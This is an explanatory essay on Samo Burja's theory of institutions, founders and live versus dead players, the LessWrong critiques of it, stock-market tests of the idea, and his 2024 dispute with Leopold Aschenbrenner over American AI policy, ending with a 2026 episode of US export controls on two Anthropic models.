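# Samo Burja on institutions, live players and AI labs: the Palladium essays and related work

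## Burja's theory of institutions and where he set it out

Samo Burja is a Slovenian political analyst who studies how institutions form and why they decay. In 2017 he founded Bismarck Analysis, a consulting firm that sells research on institutions and strategy. He also writes for Palladium, an American magazine of essays on politics, technology and the history of civilisations, and sits on its editorial board. The American Governance Foundation publishes the magazine, which describes its subject as "governance futurism". When Palladium interviewed him in July 2020, Burja also held research fellowships at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, and the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in centuries rather than years.

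Burja's central claim, which he calls Great Founder Theory, is that a few people design the institutions a society runs on, and that those institutions keep shaping events long after their designers die. When the institutions decay, the society decays too. The name is a deliberate variation on Great Man theory, the older view that exceptional individuals make history through their deeds. Burja told Palladium that he would look at a general's military reforms and largely ignore the general's victory in battle, unless a founder died in the aftermath.

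He also disagrees with structural theories, which explain events through large populations or material inventions such as the steam engine, although he describes himself as more or less a determinist. He thinks society does produce its founders, but nobody can predict which prophet or entrepreneur a given society will produce, or what that person will want. So he takes founders as given and asks what they are doing and how hard it is for them to change their society.

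### The writings

Burja first set out the theory in 2018 in a series of posts on his website. He also posted them on LessWrong, a forum whose members care about careful reasoning and, in many cases, about the risks of AI. Several of the posts are excerpts from a book draft. *On Building Theories of History* starts with the morning papers after Barack Obama's election in 2008. Some journalists credited Obama and his campaign, others pointed to wider forces, and each relied on an unstated theory of what drives history. Burja thinks everybody has such a theory. He told Palladium that people in Silicon Valley who say they want to advance technology are assuming that technology drives history and that its progress improves human lives.

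The draft itself was already fairly complete by August 2018. Burja (2018), in *Great Founder Theory*, version 1.43, arranged the material in three parts:

- "Key Concepts" has chapters on theories of history, social technology, traditions of knowledge, live and dead players, and borrowed and owned power.
- "Core Theory" begins with competition for power and a long treatment of empires, then takes up functional institutions and succession before it reaches the chapter that gives the book its name.
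- The supplementary documents are one essay on bureaucracies and another on why institutional failure comes as a surprise.

A later manuscript, dated 2020, has the same title. "Functional Institutions are the Exception" is probably the piece to read first. Burja told a critic on LessWrong that he had written much of the rest as an "extension and decompression of this essay". He conceded that the essay gave little evidence when read alone, but defended its brevity by comparing it to a mathematical proof, where the simplest valid version is the best. He thinks academic writers pile up signs of diligence that any student knows how to fake.

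Burja kept posting on LessWrong for some years after that. The essays listed on his profile there include ones on hidden knowledge, on honours as an incentive for achievement, and on why he was writing a book. By then, though, his main outlet was Palladium, where his author page listed fourteen pieces as of November 2026.

| First published | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2019 | What Botswana Can Teach Us About Political Stability | How one African elite avoided the usual crises |
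| 28 May 2020 | How Social Engineering Drives Technology | What a society needs before it can adopt an invention |
| 10 July 2020 | How Late Zhou China Reverse-Engineered a Civilization | Ancient attempts to recover lost practices |
| 19 August 2020 | Reform Is Driven by Rising Elites | How powerful people and newcomers to power behave |
| 19 October 2020 | The Centralized Internet Is Inevitable | Control and censorship online |
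| 24 March 2021 | The End of Industrial Society | An industrial revolution that stopped early |
| 17 May 2021 | Why Civilization Is Older Than We Thought | New archaeological finds |
| 3 October 2022 | Science Needs Sovereigns | Powerful patrons of unorthodox ideas |
| 8 December 2022 | On the State of the Art With Laibach | Interview with a Slovenian music group |
| 7 March 2023 | Our Knowledge of History Decays Over Time | The steady loss of evidence (with Ben Landau-Taylor) |
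| 8 December 2023 | "The Universe Wants Us to Take Her Clothes Off" With Grimes | Interview with the musician |
| 1 March 2024 | The First World Government | American hegemony |
| 8 March 2024 | Why Civilizations Collapse | How people perceive decline |
| 31 May 2024 | The City Makes the Civilization | Cities as the basis of civilisation |

None of the fourteen is about AI labs, the organisations that train the most capable AI models, although the conversations with Laibach and Grimes cover artificial intelligence among other topics. Burja discusses the labs mainly in the newsletter Bismarck Brief and in one long interview.

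Bismarck's analysts write the Brief's articles, and the author is not always Burja, so an unsigned or co-written judgement there is evidence of the firm's views and only indirectly of his. Burja speaks for himself on Live Players, the weekly podcast he presents with the investor Erik Torenberg. The podcast is named after one of his concepts and covers subjects including the future of universities, Chinese energy strategy and falling birth rates.

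The interview is *AI Live Players*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution in which Burja talks for nearly an hour and a half with the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who mostly interviews people building AI systems. They recorded it during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and by early October Burja's own podcast, Live Players, had rebroadcast it as *AI's Impact on Geopolitics*. They begin with the state of AI as a science, then discuss universities, the supply of advanced chips, and the rivalry between the United States and China. Later they discuss autonomous weapons and criticise the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had called that summer for an American national effort to build superintelligence first.

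Burja told Labenz that AI is a good test of a thinker because it forces people to bring out every model of the world they have and check which assumptions still hold. He also urged caution about forecasts, saying that engineers had run far ahead of theory and that a large training run was really a scientific experiment, more like running a particle collider than launching a product. He said that even a simple table of which company holds the most compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) needs revising every six months. The interview is now more than two years old, so its judgements about particular companies may be out of date, though the vocabulary he used to make them has changed much less.

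### The vocabulary

Burja uses *institution* to mean a lasting system of people and procedures, such as a company, a government agency or a university. One of his examples is the Catholic Church, which has its own law and a clear division of offices. He agrees with the sociologists who call institutions social constructs, but points out that his house is also a construct and nobody concludes from this that it should be torn down.

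Burja calls the methods by which an institution organises people *social technology*. The term covers any designed way of shaping behaviour, such as a court, a system of conscription or an organised religion. In his fullest example, Napoleon, Burja is more interested in the national draft, the central command's delegation of decisions to subordinates, and the legal code than in the victories. Many European states kept the code after driving out the French armies. Burja thinks innovation in social technology is much scarcer than innovation in machines, and that this scarcity often determines how far a civilisation can develop. Social technology also needs people who practise it, as a legal code has no effect without judges who know how to use it.

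Burja counts some beliefs as social technology, such as Silicon Valley's idea of the heroic company founder. He guesses that about 80% of the valley's companies would exist without this belief, and that the other 20% would be the most interesting ones. He gave no source for the figure, which is best read as illustrative.

A *founder* is the person who designs an institution and understands it well enough to change it. The word covers prophets and lawgivers as well as entrepreneurs. Joseph Smith, who founded the Mormon church, started at the edge of American society and built a new centre around himself. Burja takes this to show that a founder need not begin with power or position. Founders are limited to the materials their society offers and to what they can do in one lifetime.

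If the design is good, the result is a *functional institution*, one that does the job its founder built it to do. Burja thinks these are rare. He gave Labenz the example of the research university, which the Prussians designed in the nineteenth century to protect a small number of obsessive scholars from ordinary social pressure so that they could do science. Other countries copied the model and expanded it to serve much of the population, and the university became a necessary step in a career. Burja argues that its two jobs now conflict, because it sorts young people into professions by rewarding agreeableness, but science depends on people who are willing to say that the current approach is wrong. The buildings and degrees survive, and outsiders can find it hard to see that anything has changed.

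Many institutions are wholly or partly *bureaucracies*, which Burja judges less harshly than most critics of government do. He defines a bureaucracy as a machine made of people, meant to save a competent person's time. Someone sets one up when a task is too large for one person and nobody is both able and trustworthy enough to take it over. The staff follow a script because the designer does not trust them to improvise. Whatever authority they have is *borrowed power*, which a superior can easily take back, as opposed to *owned power*, which its holder can keep.

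Burja classifies bureaucracies by whether somebody can still rewrite their rules. An *owned bureaucracy* has such a person. The owner is usually the creator, who knows why each rule is there, though a successor who has learned the workings thoroughly can also own it. Formal rank does not confer ownership, so a chief executive who does not understand how the company fits together is, on this definition, another bureaucrat. An *abandoned bureaucracy* has no owner. It may run well for a time, but when circumstances change, nobody is left who can adapt the rules intelligently.

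Burja defined these terms without giving cases, and readers have since proposed some. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's bridges, highways and parks through public authorities he created and ran, fits the description of an owner well. The Tennessee Valley Authority may be an example of the abandoned kind. The US government set it up in 1933 to develop a poor region, largely through dams and electricity, and it has outlived both its creators and the Depression. It fits less well because it also worked on fertiliser and farming methods from its first years, and it is hard to say which script it was meant to follow.

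Owned bureaucracies become abandoned ones through what Burja calls the *succession problem*, the difficulty of handing on both the power and the skill needed to run an institution. A successor may inherit only one of the two, which leaves the institution with no one able to direct it. In the 2019 essay, Burja uses Botswana as an example of success, crediting its elite with dealing prudently with succession and other dangers that have wrecked comparable states. He thinks most large organisations in rich countries did not manage succession. In a comment on *The Succession Problem*, one of the LessWrong posts, he wrote that old agencies and corporations "took on a life of their own" once human oversight of them had lapsed.

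A founder can transfer power by signing a document, but skill is harder to transfer. This is partly because much of it belongs to what Burja calls *intellectual dark matter*, knowledge that outsiders cannot see but can infer because the institution would not work without it. An heir to the institution may not know which parts of this knowledge he lacks. Some of it is deliberately kept secret, as the design of the atomic bomb was from the Soviet Union in 1946. Nobody has managed to write down other parts. Burja's example is surgery, where excellent surgeons are far better than mediocre ones and patients keep trusting old surgeons whose hands have begun to shake.

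The last pair of terms, live and dead players, describes what an outsider sees. A *live player* is a person or tightly coordinated group able to do things it has not done before. A *dead player* works from a script and cannot do new things. The examples in *Live versus Dead Players* include Russia, which Burja counted as live partly because of its military intervention in Syria. He argued that this was new for modern Russia, whose real reach had shrunk to the former Soviet republics since 1991. He drew the same distinction between Apple under Steve Jobs and Apple under Tim Cook.

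Burja meant his model of live and dead players for prediction, above all in contests, where it is useful to know whether an opponent can surprise you. A dead player may be very large and very dangerous, but someone who knows its script can guess its next move. Some readers took "live" as praise, but Burja replied that he was not claiming it was a happy or desirable condition.

Live players and founders overlap but are not the same, and *The Great Founder Theory of History*, an interview on the investor podcast Invest Like The Best, covers the difference in a separate segment. Doing something new in Syria was enough to make Russia a live player, whereas Joseph Smith was a founder who left a church behind him. An organisation is usually live while its founder is in charge, because the founder can rewrite its procedures. If the succession then fails, the organisation keeps its staff and budget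 but only repeats what it already knows how to do. Anyone who wants to build something new has to find a way around it, and Burja warned the Palladium audience that this will often look illegitimate, because the people inside the old institution have strong reasons to object.

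## The case for the two concepts and the objections to it

In "Functional Institutions are the Exception", Burja argues that working institutions are rare and that the ones we have work because of founders. His four premises support the claim about rarity much better than the claim about founders.

### The argument about institutions

Burja begins by saying that some institutions of any given type outperform the rest by orders of magnitude. Anyone who has seen only ordinary examples will therefore underestimate what an institution of that type can do.

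He then explains why the world does not look more broken than it does. The institutions we see work well enough to persist, but he gives little credit for this to human skill and attributes it to selection, since the worst institutions have already disappeared. Crediting skill would be like admiring the builders of an old town without considering that the badly built houses fell down centuries ago.

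Burja's next premise is that an institution's ability to do a hard job reliably is a sign that somebody designed it. Its many parts, such as its ways of hiring people, checking their work and paying for it, have to fit together. Finally, he thinks it is much harder to fix a dysfunctional institution than to create a functional one from scratch. A reformer has to discover why each rule exists while working among people whose jobs depend on the rules.

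Unequal performance and selection are enough to make functional institutions rare, but they don't settle where the good ones come from, because luck can also produce enormous differences. Suppose a thousand identical firms each have an even chance, every year, of growing by 60% or shrinking by 40%. After twenty years, the typical firm has had ten good years and ten bad ones, and is about a third smaller. About one firm in fifty has had at least fifteen good years and is at least 89 times its original size, which makes it more than a hundred times as large as the typical firm. Burja presumably has in mind differences in the quality of work, which are harder to attribute to luck than differences in size.

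So the founder comes into the argument only through the claim that working machinery implies a designer, and that claim fits poorly with what Burja says about selection. Selection is the standard explanation of how complicated working things can arise without a designer. English judges built up the common law case by case over centuries, and no single person planned it. A defender of Burja could answer that selection needs many generations and fairly exact copying, and that large institutions have neither. That answer seems reasonable for something as new and unusual as the Prussian research university, but it is weaker for legal customs or trading practices that thousands of people adjusted over a long time.

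The premise about repair matters mainly as advice, since it suggests that ambitious people should start something new. But a fair comparison has to count the new institutions that failed, which are easy to forget because of the selection effect Burja describes. Even companies that reach the stock market often do not stay there long. The median American stock appears in the main research database for 7.5 years, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* (2018), although many listings end because of takeovers rather than failure.

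### Telling a live player from a dead one

*Live versus Dead Players* argues that the ability to do new things depends on two conditions. The people involved must coordinate tightly, so that they can act quickly on a new decision. They also need a living tradition of knowledge, meaning they understand why their methods work and can extend them. Staff who have inherited only the outward form of a method can repeat it but are stuck when it stops working.

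Outsiders can rarely inspect either condition directly, so they have to judge by behaviour. "How to Use Bureaucracies", another of the 2018 posts, describes some signs to look for. Burja expects a bureaucracy to behave in stereotyped ways and to misjudge anything its paperwork has no category for. If it has an owner, it will eventually reorganise in response to a large enough challenge. In a tightly coordinated group, several people besides the leader can use their own judgement, and the group may quickly change how it understands its work in response to a threat or an offer.

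Money can make these signs misleading. A rich dead player can buy a young company, hire consultants or pay for a dozen experiments, and each will look like a new move to outsiders, though buying companies may itself be the script the player follows. How the organisation handles a problem that money cannot solve is more revealing, as is whether the people it acquired can still do anything new two years later.

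An observer can also make the opposite mistake. Burja notes that some organisations pretend to be bureaucracies on paper to comply with the law. He also imagines a senior assistant who researches a problem and puts three options to an absent owner. The assistant makes option B attractive and spoils A and C, or writes the one point he cares about into all three. In Burja's terms, he has turned borrowed power into owned power. The owner has lost control even though the assistant followed every rule, and someone reading the organisation's procedures would never find out who is in control.

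### The debate on LessWrong

The most common complaint in 2018 was about evidence. One reader of "Functional Institutions are the Exception" found the points interesting but "sorely lacking positive and negative examples". Another liked the essay and agreed with much of it, but noticed that it made bold claims one after another and supported them mostly with anecdotes and simple models. This reader wanted someone to be able to produce a rigorous version if asked, but did not expect every post to be rigorous.

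Burja replied that the books and articles he had linked were necessary reading, and that the essay belonged about halfway through his book draft, after the material that prepares readers for it. He also defended brevity with the comparison to a mathematical proof described earlier. The comparison does not help him much. A short proof is complete because a reader can check every step on the page, but a reader can only check whether some institutions outperform others a hundredfold by looking at cases.

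"How to Use Bureaucracies" drew a similar request for real examples, preferably several for each claim. A reader who knew the academic literature made a more damaging objection, that individuals neither design nor control most bureaucracies. This reader recommended James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* and work by William Niskanen and Herbert Simon. The reader thought Charles Perrow's *Organizational Analysis* refuted Burja most directly, because its first chapter explains why it is unhelpful to treat an organisation as a function of its members or its leader.

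The critic argued that bureaucracies are unresponsive because of their size. In this account, an organisation's behaviour largely matches its owner's goals while the group is small, but the overlap falls off at around a dozen people and almost disappears in larger organisations, even new ones. The critic's example was the US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002 with a clear goal. The critic thought that goal had immediately become irrelevant to how the department worked.

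A LessWrong moderator who had already promoted the post replied that size and ownership could both matter. A large bureaucracy is harder to get right, much as a large program is likely to contain more bugs, and it can have several owners who want different things. The moderator, who admitted knowing little about the department, doubted that its stated goal had ever been the real one and suspected that older bureaucracies had helped to create it. That suspicion was sound, as the department combined twenty-two existing agencies. The department is a poor test of either theory because it was huge from the start and never had a single designer with full control. Burja commented that people sometimes steer bureaucratic growth deliberately, and that the official work is then a pretext for increasing central power.

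Robert Moses is a better test. The reader who proposed him counted four public authorities he started, three commissions he ran and a parks council he chaired, and judged all eight both owned and effective. If that is right, one person can keep control of organisations much larger than a dozen people. Another reader pointed out that Moses had no training as an architect, engineer or city planner, so the "competent person" in Burja's definition need not be a technical expert. A reader of Robert Caro's biography thought that Moses did good work only when it suited his interests, so an owner can evidently keep a bureaucracy effective for his own purposes without making it serve the public.

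Readers disagreed about whether the Tennessee Valley Authority fits Burja's account of why bureaucracies exist. The reader who raised the example said it did not, because developing a regional economy was never a routine task that a competent person might delegate to save time. Another replied that it fitted Burja's system well, as an abandoned and ineffective bureaucracy. But Burja says that abandoned bureaucracies quickly become ineffective, and the Authority still supplies electricity to about ten million people. Either it has had capable owners whom nobody in the discussion identified, or an organisation can run on old rules for much longer than he allows.

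Some other objections concerned the categories themselves. One reader pointed out that real organisations are partly owned and partly abandoned, and effective to some degree, whereas Burja's two labels are yes-or-no. The same reader thought the whole subject was a special case of the principal-agent problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone to act on your behalf when their interests differ from yours. Another reader defended bureaucracy on the grounds that it is often good that no one can rewrite the rules at will, a benefit Burja's definition leaves out. If a governor's grandchild and a newcomer both want to build a large house, they must apply to the same office and pay the same fee, and at least in theory they get the same answer.

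There was also some argument about whether individuals matter as much as Burja thinks. A reader of his post on Great Founder Theory suggested, semi-seriously, that none of us would exist if Genghis Khan's parents had waited an hour before having sex. The same reader thought that broader forces might shape the circumstances in which people act and still leave a good deal to the individuals involved. Burja granted in that discussion that some environments favour high-fidelity transfer more than others. This is a larger concession than it looks, because if conditions affect whether successors learn what founders knew, they also affect which institutions last.

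In 2019, almost a year after "How to Use Bureaucracies" appeared, a LessWrong moderator "curated" it, which means recommending it to the whole site. The moderator wrote that it is fairly easy to philosophise about society from an armchair, and encouraged Burja to rewrite this post and others with examples and evidence. The moderator promoted the post anyway, having watched a couple of bureaucracies form over the previous year in roughly the way Burja described. After a couple of people raised concerns privately, the moderator explained that curation was not peer review. The curation shows that at least one careful reader found the model useful, which is a much lower standard than showing that it is true.

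### Judging before the outcome

"Live player" is supposed to help with prediction, so it matters whether anyone can apply the label in advance. The definition refers to an ability, which an organisation can have before using it. But observers mostly infer the ability from something new that the organisation has already done, so the label is useful only if the organisation surprises them again.

The label is also easy to defend against contrary evidence. If a supposedly dead company does something new, an observer can say that it was live all along, or that it bought the new idea from someone else. If a supposedly live company does nothing new for five years, the observer can say that it may be waiting. "Dead" is easier to test because it implies that the organisation follows a script, so someone who applies the label should be able to write down its next move. "Live" implies only that something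 unexpected will happen, which is usually true over a long enough period.

A fair test would need a dated list of live and dead players, with reasons, and a comparison with what a well-informed person without Burja's vocabulary would have guessed. It would also have to judge liveness separately from success, because a live player can lose everything trying something new and a dead one can earn steady profits for decades from a script that still works.

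### Share prices as evidence

Bismarck Brief, the newsletter of Burja's consulting firm, published a study in 2025 called "Identifying Live Players Who Outperform the Stock Market". The title alone is weak evidence. To check the claim, a reader would need to know which companies the analysts included, when they first called each one live, whether they dropped any, which index they compared them with, over what dates, and with what returns. Bismarck also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells research on institutions and a record of beating the market would be good advertising.

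Even a sound result would measure something slightly different from liveness. If investors know that a company has an exceptional founder, the share price will already reflect this, and the shares may do no better than average. To beat the market, Bismarck would have to find live players that other investors had missed or undervalued.

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research software, ran a comparable test with a criterion that anyone can observe. It looked at companies still led by their founders in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. From January 2022 to January 2026 these companies returned 118% on average, against about 59% for the index. But the list is based on who led the companies in January 2026. A founder whose company did badly may have lost the job by then, and a company that did badly enough may have left the index. The list also includes firms that grew fast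 enough to join the index during those four years, and counts their gains from before they joined. All of this raises the average by an amount that the test cannot measure.

Fame might also explain a good result. Ptak (2026), in *The Best Stock-Picker in Recent Years?*, looked at leveraged single-stock funds, which multiply the daily movement of one company's shares. The stocks that fund companies chose for these products did extremely well, and Ptak jokingly credits the marketing department. Presumably the companies wanted names that customers would recognise and find exciting. If a list made for marketing reasons could do so well in recent years, a list of much-discussed companies with famous founders might have done well too, without any special insight into institutions.

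All such comparisons are hard to interpret because stock returns are so unevenly distributed. Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, measured how much wealth each American stock created for its shareholders over about ninety years from 1926. Half of the total came from 86 stocks, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, and 96% of stocks together did no better than one-month government bills. His later work on about 64,000 companies in 43 countries found an even more lopsided pattern, as he explained in Morningstar's *Only 2.4% of companies deliver all net shareholder wealth*. This happens because returns compound. Most stocks lose money over their whole time in the American data, but a few multiply so many times that the market as a whole does very well.

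Rekenthaler (2021) found that even among the thousand biggest American stocks, only a fifth beat the stock index between 2011 and 2020. Most people's single favourite pick would therefore have lost to the index over that decade.

A hypothetical portfolio shows how this can affect an average. Suppose an analyst names ten live players and invests $1,000 in each, and the index returns 60% over the next four years.

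| Company | Return | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| A | −60% | $400 |
| B | −40% | $600 |
| C | −20% | $800 |
| D | 0% | $1,000 |
| E | 10% | $1,100 |
| F | 20% | $1,200 |
| G | 30% | $1,300 |
| H | 40% | $1,400 |
| I | 50% | $1,500 |
| J | 900% | $10,000 |

The $10,000 has become $19,300, a return of 93%, and the analyst can truthfully say that the list beat the index by 33 percentage points. But nine of the ten companies trailed the index, and the median return was 15%. The $9,000 invested in companies other than J grew to only $9,300.

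An analyst with no skill could get the same result. If one stock in fifty grows tenfold, ten picked at random will include at least one about 18% of the time. If twenty newsletters each picked ten stocks this way, three or four would have a company J to write about, and readers would probably hear less from the others.

Burja could fairly reply that his theory predicts this pattern. If a few institutions outperform the rest by orders of magnitude, a good list should include a few enormous winners, and an investor who owned company J would not care about the median. But the analyst called ten companies live, and the profit depends on being right about one of them. That is close to a single observation, and separating skill from luck would take many such lists, each with its publication date.

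## Governments and technology firms as actors

In three of his magazine essays, Burja argues that powerful people or organisations decide whether a technology spreads, control networks once they have spread, and get new scientific ideas a hearing. In 2024 he used much the same reasoning to attack a plan for American AI policy.

### Technology, networks and patrons

In *How Social Engineering Drives Technology*, Burja (2020) argues that an invention becomes a technology only when it has a stable place in the way people work and live, and that organisations have to create that place. He disagrees with the common view that inventions disrupt society. His main example is the car. Somebody had to teach millions of people to drive, build the roads and give drivers somewhere to go, such as a suburb or a fast food restaurant. Advertising then made people want a car and showed them how to use one.

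Burja doubts that committees can support contrarian ideas, because such ideas by definition lack a majority. The Manhattan Project and the NASA of the moon landings avoided this problem because each had a clear goal and the government lent its leaders enough power to reach it. By 2020, Burja thought NASA had decayed. He credited SpaceX's upcoming crewed launch to Elon Musk, a live player who had worked around the agency while selling to it.

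Burja says the way of life that came with cars was "designed, not discovered", but that doesn't follow from the fact that cars needed roads and drivers. Americans had registered more than 20 million cars by 1929, long before Congress funded the interstate highways in 1956. Road boards, builders and families had made many separate decisions by then. Burja also suggested that self-driving cars might be novelties, like an eighteenth-century automaton with beautiful handwriting, but Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities.

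ChatGPT is a harder case for Burja, since nobody reorganised society before it spread. A defender could say that smartphones and search engines had already prepared its users. But Burja told The Cognitive Revolution that two or three different design decisions could probably have stopped it from going viral, which makes its spread sound more like the result of luck than of social engineering.

Burja published *The Centralized Internet Is Inevitable* (2020) five days after Twitter locked the accounts of the New York Post and a White House press secretary. The Post had run a story on leaked emails about Joe Biden's son, and Twitter stopped users from sharing it even in private messages. He concluded that Twitter's staff, rather than editors, now decided who counted as a journalist.

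Burja argues that the internet helps companies and states far more than individuals, because it stores what people buy, read and write, and this information is valuable only in bulk. He doesn't expect encryption to change this. Users prefer convenient commercial software, governments put pressure on the firms that write it, and all software runs on machines from a factory in some government's territory. He also points out that nobody expects Chinese hackers to defeat Chinese censorship, though they have the skill. He is not especially gloomy about this, because the printing press also helped to centralise society and he thinks it did far more good than harm.

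"Inevitable" is too strong, though. Burja wrote that governments would not tolerate encryption without backdoors, "so it won't be built", but WhatsApp had switched on end-to-end encryption for about a billion people four years earlier. The UnPopulist's *How the Internet Became a Tool for Domination and Control* traces the same concentration of power to the network's architecture and the business models of its new middlemen, both of which people can change, at least in principle.

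The third essay, *Science Needs Sovereigns* (2022), is about patrons. Most of us can't judge claims outside our own field, so we rely on the standing of whoever makes them. Burja's example is Alexey Guzey, who had no academic post when he compiled a long list of factual errors in the book *Why We Sleep*. Wikipedia's editors repeatedly added and removed references to his work, and kept them for good only after a BBC radio programme covered it, though there was no particular reason to think the programme's staff understood sleep science.

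Burja argues that committees can only recognise work that already has credentials. A new field has none, so someone powerful has to give it standing, as Charles II did when he chartered the Royal Society. Burja thinks the Turkish government did the same for Göbekli Tepe, an 11,000-year-old site whose excavator had more success with Turkish officials than with Western academics.

Burja also supplies the best counterexample. Stalin's support for Trofim Lysenko, a biologist who rejected Mendelian genetics, set Soviet genetics back by decades. Burja replies that rulers must give prestige to people who deserve it. But this assumes that rulers can tell who deserves it, and the reason for relying on credentials was that this is hard to judge.

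Bureaucracies can make good bets, contrary to the claim that they "can only pretend" to. Stuart Buck, an expert on philanthropy, argued for eccentric donors in a later Palladium essay, citing Katalin Karikó, whose academic career suffered because funders saw no potential in the ideas that led to Covid vaccines. But public grants to her colleague Drew Weissman helped pay for their work. Buck told Faster, Please!, in *Funding outside the box*, that rich people can fund anything they want, but private money could not replace the tens of billions of dollars a year in proposed cuts to American public science.

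### The argument with Aschenbrenner

In the 2024 interview, Labenz summarised Aschenbrenner's plan in four steps. The United States would hold China back, bring the AI labs and the security services together to protect their secrets, use the resulting lead to solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), and then offer China a share of the benefits.

Aschenbrenner gives his reasons in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to act as billions of automated scientists and to compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with better sensors and guided weapons destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He doesn't want an authoritarian government to have an advantage like that. He says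 he doesn't know what the right values are and trusts societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes, so his stated reason is not just that American values are better.

The lead is also meant to improve safety. He argues that nobody would dare to slow down if the lead were only two months, but that with a two-year lead the leading side could pause for six months or move much of its compute to alignment research. He would approach China only once it was clear that America would win, and would offer non-interference and the peaceful benefits of the technology in return for safety rules. He thinks an earlier treaty would probably fail because each side could gain too much by secretly racing ahead.

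Burja told The Cognitive Revolution that the United States cannot credibly promise to share once it has won. He argued that it let Germany and Japan rebuild after 1945 because it needed them against the Soviet Union, and that without that threat it might have stripped Germany of its industry. China would refuse the deal because it would have no leverage over an America that had already won.

Aschenbrenner does have a precedent in the offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build bombs, which many countries accepted and honored. But that precedent is a poor guide to China, which tested its own bomb in 1964, four years before the non-proliferation treaty opened for signature, and which the treaty allowed to keep its weapons. Nobody has persuaded a great power to accept lasting inferiority in return for a promise of generosity, so Burja seems to be right about this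 step.

He next objected to the phrase "we solve alignment", asking "Who is we?" He could not name any set of institutions or political forces in the US government that would reach an accurate scientific understanding of alignment and then act on it through committees. The alternative would be a benevolent dictator of AI, who on Aschenbrenner's own premises would also be dictator of the planet.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because Aschenbrenner needs officials to protect a lead while researchers do the science. But somebody would still have to order the six-month pause over the objections of generals and investors. Burja is right to ask who, though he has no answer of his own. Near the end, Labenz asked him several questions at once, including how countries might coordinate if AI began to look dangerous, and Burja chose to answer the one about his personal use of AI tools.

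Burja argued that America can make its technology secure against China only by making it secure against its own citizens. Somebody would eventually leak, as Edward Snowden did. He asked whether the government would then remove every copy and mention from the Western internet, perhaps using AI to find them. He added that his 2020 essay had unfortunately aged well. He was willing to harden military systems, but thought the commercial side had to stay open or become "structurally tyrannical".

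Some of his evidence was shaky. He said that Canadians who gave $50 to the 2022 truckers' protest had lost their bank accounts, but the Canadian police said they had not given banks a list of donors.

The security argument also fails to distinguish between different kinds of secret. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a file. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* proposes keeping such files in fortress-like data centres, and citizens could still use a model without being able to copy its weights. Ideas are harder to protect. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the key algorithmic recipe in a one-hour call, so protecting it would mean watching the people who know it. That would be a serious intrusion on researchers, but a much narrower one than policing the whole internet.

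Burja granted that slowing China might make sense if superintelligence were five years away, but he offered to bet that it was not. His reply therefore depends partly on his belief that superintelligence will take longer.

### His alternative

Burja would treat China as an economic competitor for the next fifty years. He thinks its leaders are orthodox Marxists who expect to dominate by owning the means of production, and that American talk of national security will only encourage them to build up their military. "Skynet is not just a movie", he told Labenz, "it's a Pentagon pitch deck". He fears that a military contest would lead developers to put safety second and train AI systems to win zero-sum games.

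Burja regards the United States as a manufacturing peer of Germany rather than China, and says it would lose a race to build hardware. He says that even TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has unit costs about 50% higher in America. So he wants the government to buy American-made chips and to designate one special economic zone, probably in a port city or perhaps in Virginia, with as few regulations as possible. He expects choosing a single zone to be politically difficult because Congress likes to spread money over all fifty states, as it does with NASA. He would also greatly expand electricity generation, where high American wages matter less.

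Aschenbrenner agrees with Burja that China could build faster than the United States. He notes that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He concludes that America must protect its lead in algorithms, while Burja concludes that it should avoid the race until it has rebuilt its industry.

Burja's last proposal is an AI version of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. DARPA gives individual programme managers wide discretion, which is close to the patronage he recommended in 2022. He would mix ideologies among the new agency's directors and cap effective altruists at half. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many work on AI risk. Burja objects that utilitarians are supposed to think about the whole world, so their loyalty to the United States is incidental. He would apply the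 same cap to the movement's opponents, who want faster AI development. He also warned that patriots can be foolish, as in imperial Japan, where it was unpatriotic to suggest that the country might lose to America.

Burja says it is extremely risky to bring companies and government closer together, yet his programme would make the government a major customer for American chips. These positions are in tension because a buyer of that size can ask for favours.

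### Washington takes control of two models

In June 2026 the US government demonstrated its power over the labs. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing programme for the most capable models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) in Foreign Policy In Focus, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

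Here an order aimed at foreigners did lock out American citizens, much as Burja had warned. But this only partly confirms his warning, because the officials were worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and nobody had to censor the internet or hunt for leaked secrets. Better identity checks might have let most Americans keep their access.

The episode fits his 2020 essay more closely, in which he wrote that commercial software would always come under government pressure. OpenAI complied with the government's request without a formal order, releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June and delaying the wider launch until officials approved it in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology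 think tank, had reached a similar view by late June in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The White House's response to Fable fits Burja's definition of a live player, since a small group coordinated quickly and used an old power in a new way. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a handful of senior officials who spent a frantic day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, then imposed the controls when it did not. Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the safeguards only the day before. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the law was a strained fit. The export category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in 2025.

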